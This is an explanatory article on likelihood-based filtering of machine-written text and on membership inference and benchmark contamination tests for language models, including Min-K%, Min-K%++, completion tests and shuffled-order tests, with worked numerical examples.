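A likelihood filter deletes documents that a scoring model predicts too well. These include some human writing, either because the model has memorised it, as with the US Constitution, or because it follows a formula.

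*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) suggests which human documents are most at risk. It studied the Pile, a large public collection of training text, and measured what percentage of the seven-word runs in documents held out from training also occurred in the training part. The average was 41% for biomedical papers, 62% for legal documents and 77% for computer code, even though the Pile's creators had already removed duplicate documents. Shared phrases make a low perplexity likely but don't guarantee it.

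Suppose a corpus has 900,000 human documents and 100,000 machine-made ones, and 5% of the human documents are formulaic. Fast-DetectGPT caught 60.3% of machine text and flagged 0.28% of human documents in the NormDetect experiment on web pages. Apply those rates here, but assume that the filter flags 10% of the formulaic documents:

| | Before | Removed | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine-made | 100,000 | 60,300 | 39,700 |
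| Human, formulaic | 45,000 | 4,500 | 40,500 |
| Human, other | 855,000 | 2,394 | 852,606 |

Filtering cuts the machine share from 10% to 4.3%, but about two thirds of the human documents it removes come from one twentieth of the human writing. The remaining data would contain less legal or technical prose, even though the overall false positive rate is under 1%. This kind of filter thins out the most conventional writing, unlike model collapse, which erases rare wording.

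The filter does much worse when the machine text comes from models it rarely detects. On the PNAS abstracts, Fast-DetectGPT typically caught 4.3% of the rewrites with a 1% false positive rate. At those rates, the filter would remove 4,300 machine documents and 9,000 human ones, and the machine share would fall only from 10% to 9.7%.

Scores that adjust for expected surprise, such as those of Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, should spare some formulaic text, but not memorised text.

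### Min-K% and Min-K%++

The same weakness is useful for finding memorised text. Membership inference tests whether a text was in a model's training data, and the simplest version flags texts with low perplexity under that model. A company that wants to know whether a benchmark leaked can run the test on the benchmark's questions.

In *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) improved on plain perplexity with a method called Min-K%. They reasoned that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few very surprising words, while a text from the training data contains fewer. Min-K% therefore averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely k% of tokens, with k usually set to 20. A higher average suggests that the text was in the training data.

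Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Min-K%++*, pointed out that a token can have a low probability simply because many continuations are possible. They first standardise each token,

z = (log p(x) − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability that the model expects at that position. They then average the lowest k% of these z values. For "The dog ate the violin", the toy model from the beginning gives:

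| Token | Log-probability | Expected (μ) | Spread (σ) | z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dog | −1.20 | −1.03 | 0.36 | −0.48 |
| ate | −1.20 | −0.90 | 0.56 | −0.54 |
| the | −0.22 | −0.61 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| violin | −3.00 | −1.03 | 0.74 | −2.65 |

With k = 25, only the lowest-scoring of the four tokens counts, so Min-K% gives −3.00 and Min-K%++ gives −2.65. If the sentence ended in "food", the scores would rise to −1.20 and −0.54.

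Fast-DetectGPT, by Bao and colleagues, uses the same quantities. It sums log p − μ over the whole passage and divides once by the combined spread, whereas Min-K%++ divides at every token and keeps only the lowest values. If every position had the same spread and Min-K%++ kept all L tokens, the Fast-DetectGPT score would be exactly √L times the Min-K%++ score. Shi and colleagues note that two older methods, DetectGPT and a membership test called the neighbourhood attack, are identical.

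Both fields also justify their formulas by arguing that the examples they look for lie on peaks of the model's probabilities. Mitchell and colleagues argued this for a model's own text. Zhang and colleagues argued that training pushes the model to form such peaks at its training examples. When they changed single pixels in an image generator's training images, the altered images were less probable than the originals. A high score could therefore mean either that the model generated the text or that it was trained on it.

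### One statistic for two questions

Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks*, prove that, under idealised conditions, the best possible statistic is the same for both tasks:

Λ(x) = P_M(x) / P_Q(x),

where P_M is the probability of the text under the model and P_Q its probability in human writing. For detecting machine text, this is a likelihood ratio like the one in the implicit reward model detector.

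For membership, the proof assumes that the model's probability for a text equals that text's share of the training data. If a text occurs three times in the training data, but would occur 0.5 times on average in a set of that size drawn from ordinary human writing, the ratio is 6. But a model that met this assumption could only repeat its training texts, so the theorem doesn't distinguish generated text from memorised text, which limits how well it applies to real models.

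Koike and colleagues ran 15 scoring methods on both tasks and ranked them by AUROC. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.66, and Binoculars came first in both. Methods that ranked high on one task therefore tended to rank high on the other, but even a top-ranked method may not be accurate on both.

Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025), in *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*, show what goes wrong when the two kinds of text meet. They tested how well membership scores separated Wikipedia articles in GPT-Neo's training data from other text. These are the AUROCs, with values above 0.5 meaning that the training articles scored higher:

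| Text compared with the training articles | Plain likelihood | Min-K%++ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human-written, not in the training data | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Written by Llama 3.1 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Written by GPT-Neo itself | 0.24 | 0.02 |

Machine text that GPT-Neo had never trained on looked more like training data than the model's actual training data did. Anyone who compares a benchmark with machine-written questions the model has never seen could therefore miss a leak. If a chatbot wrote some of a company's documents, someone testing whether a model had trained on them could wrongly conclude that it had.

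### Near-chance results and the problem of dates

Even without machine text, membership scores do poorly in a fair test. Duan and colleagues tested five methods on Pythia, a family of models trained on the Pile. The Pile's creators had set aside a random part of the collection, so the training and held-out texts came from the same sources and years. Except on computer code, no method reached an AUROC of 0.6, even on the largest model, with 12 billion parameters.

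Duan and colleagues give two main reasons. First, developers usually train on a huge collection only about once, so a single document has little effect on the model. In tests on models that had repeated their training data, the scores improved with each repetition. Second, the held-out documents share so much wording with the training documents that the distinction between the two is unclear.

Earlier results had looked much better. On WikiMIA, a benchmark that Shi and colleagues built to test membership methods, Min-K% had an average AUROC of 0.72. WikiMIA treats Wikipedia event articles created before 2017 as training data and those created from 2023 on as unseen. This guarantees correct labels, but the two groups differ in age, so a method could succeed by recognising new names and topics.

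To measure this effect, Duan and colleagues changed only the unseen articles and tested the largest Pythia model again:

| Method | Unseen articles from the same period | Unseen articles from August 2023 on | Same period, but little shared wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain likelihood | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Min-K% | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Likelihood compared with a second model | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

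The model and its training data stayed the same, so the improvement came entirely from the choice of comparison texts. Duan and colleagues could not reproduce the earlier experiments exactly and say it is unclear whether dates alone explain the higher scores. Min-K%++ shows a similar gap on the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, with an AUROC of 0.70 on short WikiMIA texts and 0.57 on the closely matched Pile texts.

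The date problem may also affect Shi and colleagues' best-known application. They concluded that GPT-3's training data included many copyrighted books, because nearly 90% of the 100 books they tested had more than half their excerpts flagged. They set the threshold for flagging an excerpt by comparing 50 books that ChatGPT was known to have memorised with 50 published in 2023. Whether an excerpt is flagged may therefore partly depend on the book's age and fame. Some of the 100 books may well have been in the training data, but the flagged share is a poor estimate of how many were.

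Small changes to training text create the opposite error, causing a method to miss it. Duan and colleagues set a threshold at which one of their methods flagged 10% of unseen documents. When they replaced a single random token in training documents, the method flagged fewer than 1% of them. A random token is far more disruptive than a careful rewording, but when they instead replaced 5% of the tokens with words of similar meaning, the same method and threshold still flagged only about 4% of the altered research papers and 8% of the altered Wikipedia articles. A leaked question could therefore go unnoticed because the copy online differs slightly from the official one.

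### Stronger attacks and larger collections

Researchers have since tried to determine whether the poor results come from weak methods or from the difficulty of the problem itself. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes and Shumailov, 2025) used one of the strongest known methods, which trains many comparison models on different selections of data. The method worked on models of up to a billion parameters, but its AUROC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Few outsiders could afford to train comparison models for a large commercial system.

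Newer scores for single texts have not changed this picture much. In a September 2026 comparison, *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) still found AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.60 for Min-K%++ on Wikipedia, general web pages and biomedical papers. Only computer code gave much higher values, up to 0.82. New methods such as *Gap-K%* (2026) still use both WikiMIA and the matched Pile texts, so it is worth checking which one a reported improvement comes from.

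Testing many documents together has been more successful, and *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) argues that membership inference works on large models only when done this way. If a single document gives an AUROC of 0.55, averaging the scores of 100 documents raises it to about 0.90, assuming the scores are independent and normally distributed. This approach suits a benchmark with hundreds of questions.

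But averaging magnifies every consistent difference between the two groups, including a difference in when the documents were written. The tester therefore needs unseen documents that closely match the suspected ones, and these often don't exist. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues use a model to generate the missing documents. Machine text scores as more familiar than human text, so they estimate that gap and correct for it. They report confident detection with few false positives, but any claim based on this method depends on the accuracy of the correction.

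Chat models may be harder to test than the base models used in most of these experiments. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, describes 2025 work on models further trained on human preferences and reports that this training erases the usual likelihood signals of contamination.

### Completing a question word for word

Another test is to give the model the first part of a benchmark question and check whether it continues with the exact wording of the rest. An exact match is stronger evidence of leakage than a perplexity score because a question can usually be finished in many sensible ways.

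Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, applied the test to several sets of mathematics problems. They gave each model the first 60% of a problem and let it continue with its top choice at every token. The table shows how often the continuation matched the original exactly:

| Problem set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC, a school competition | 42.2% | 0% |
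| AIME 2024, a harder competition | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

When given only 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of the problems correctly, while Llama answered 2.4% correctly. In one example, the related model Qwen2.5-7B was given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the question about perfect powers of 2 exactly as it is worded in MATH-500 and solved it. Llama generated a different question.

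The newer problem sets serve as a control, because if Qwen were simply good at guessing how mathematics problems end, it should have matched some of those too. When Wu and colleagues supplied 80% of each problem, both models did match 5% of LiveMathBench, so some short endings are predictable without a leak. Qwen may have seen the leaked problems on one of the many websites that post competition problems rather than in the benchmark's own file, but this makes little difference when judging its score.

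The leak also helps explain why several groups found that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its answers, raised Qwen's score on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random. When Wu and colleagues repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems, Qwen improved steadily only when the rewards were correct. They attribute the earlier gains to the model recalling memorised solutions. Arithmetic also differs from competition mathematics in ways unrelated to the leak, so the experiment supports this explanation but does not prove it.

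A variant of the test checks for knowledge of a particular dataset. *Time Travel in LLMs* (2023) prompts the model for the same completion twice, first with the dataset's name and then without it. The second prompt shows how well the model can guess the text without the name. In the paper's example, GPT-4 produced the exact text only when the prompt named the dataset.

A model's failure to complete a benchmark question is weak evidence that the benchmark didn't leak into its training data. A model can benefit from text it can't recite, and a leaked translation or paraphrase would give it the answer without the official wording.

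### Comparing the published order with shuffled orders

A benchmark's questions usually appear online in a fixed but arbitrary order. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses this order to test for leaks. A model that never trained on the file should not consistently assign a higher probability to the published order than to other orders. If a model does, the file was probably in its training data.

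In the basic version, the tester computes the log-likelihood of the whole file in its published order and in m shuffled orders. If h of the shuffled versions score higher, the p-value is (h + 1) / (m + 1). If none of 99 shuffled versions scores higher, the p-value is 0.01, meaning that a model that had not trained on the file would produce this result 1% of the time.

Reaching a much smaller p-value this way would take a very large number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues instead split the file into sections, shuffle the questions within each one, and record how far the log-likelihood of the published order exceeds the average for the shuffled orders. A standard t-test then checks whether the mean difference is above zero. For example, if 50 sections have a mean difference of 2 and a standard deviation of 5, the t statistic is 2 / (5/√50), or about 2.8, and the p-value is about 0.003.

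To test the method, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia and inserted ten test sets into the training data, each with about 1,000 questions or fewer and each a different number of times. The p-values were close to zero for every test set inserted at least ten times, and the method sometimes detected one that appeared only twice. They also audited four public models and found little evidence of widespread contamination.

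This design avoids the matching problems of other membership tests because the same questions appear on both sides of the comparison. The questions' age, subject and predictability therefore cannot explain the difference. The design also needs no unseen documents.

The test can only detect a leak that preserved the order of the questions, so it would miss a training set that contains them one at a time or in another order. The guarantee also fails if the published order has a pattern. *MEGAVERSE* (2023), a study of multilingual benchmarks, ran the test on several open models and flagged all of them except the base version of Gemma, a Google model. One of the benchmarks, XQUAD, has several questions about each paragraph, and if the file keeps them together, any model might favour that order. The Gemma result is some evidence against this explanation, since that model should have favoured such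 an order too.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in testing language models, concludes that no single method covers every kind of contamination. It recommends that auditors record what they suspect leaked, what access they had, how they calibrated the detector and checked its false positives, and how much time passed between the benchmark's release and the model's training data cutoff.

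### One predictable passage, three explanations

Suppose a company finds a 200-token explanation of compound interest in its training corpus. A scoring model gives it an average surprise of 1.0 per token, compared with 2.5 for typical human text. A chatbot may have written it, or it may come from a human-written textbook that the scoring model memorised. It may also be a plain explanation of a topic that most people would describe in similar words.

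The expected surprise is the cheapest thing to check. If it is also about 1.0, the model had few plausible choices at each point, and the low perplexity says almost nothing about the author. If it is 1.5, the passage is more predictable than the model's own probabilities imply. Both memorised text and text from a tuned chatbot tend to show this gap, so more tests are needed:

| Test | Machine-written | Memorised | Merely predictable |
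| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Give the scoring model the first half and let it continue | Usually similar content in different words | Often the exact original wording | Exact wording only where there is little choice |
| Score the passage with a model trained before it was published | Probably still low surprise | Higher surprise | Still low surprise |
| Look for dated copies | None from before capable chatbots | Copies from before the scoring model's training ended | Copies of any age, or none |
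| Have people write new explanations of the same topic | Their texts score as more surprising | Their texts score as more surprising | Their texts score about the same |

A long exact continuation is strong evidence that the scoring model trained on the passage. Even if each token independently has a 90% chance of being the model's top choice, the chance of 50 in a row is only 0.5%. The exception is a passage that the model wrote by always choosing its top token, because it would reproduce that passage from the same opening without having trained on it.

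A passage can be both machine-written and part of a model's training data. If a chatbot wrote the passage in 2023 and hundreds of websites copied it, a model trained in 2025 may have memorised it. The continuation test would then show that the passage was in the training data, but only a record of its first publication could show where it came from.
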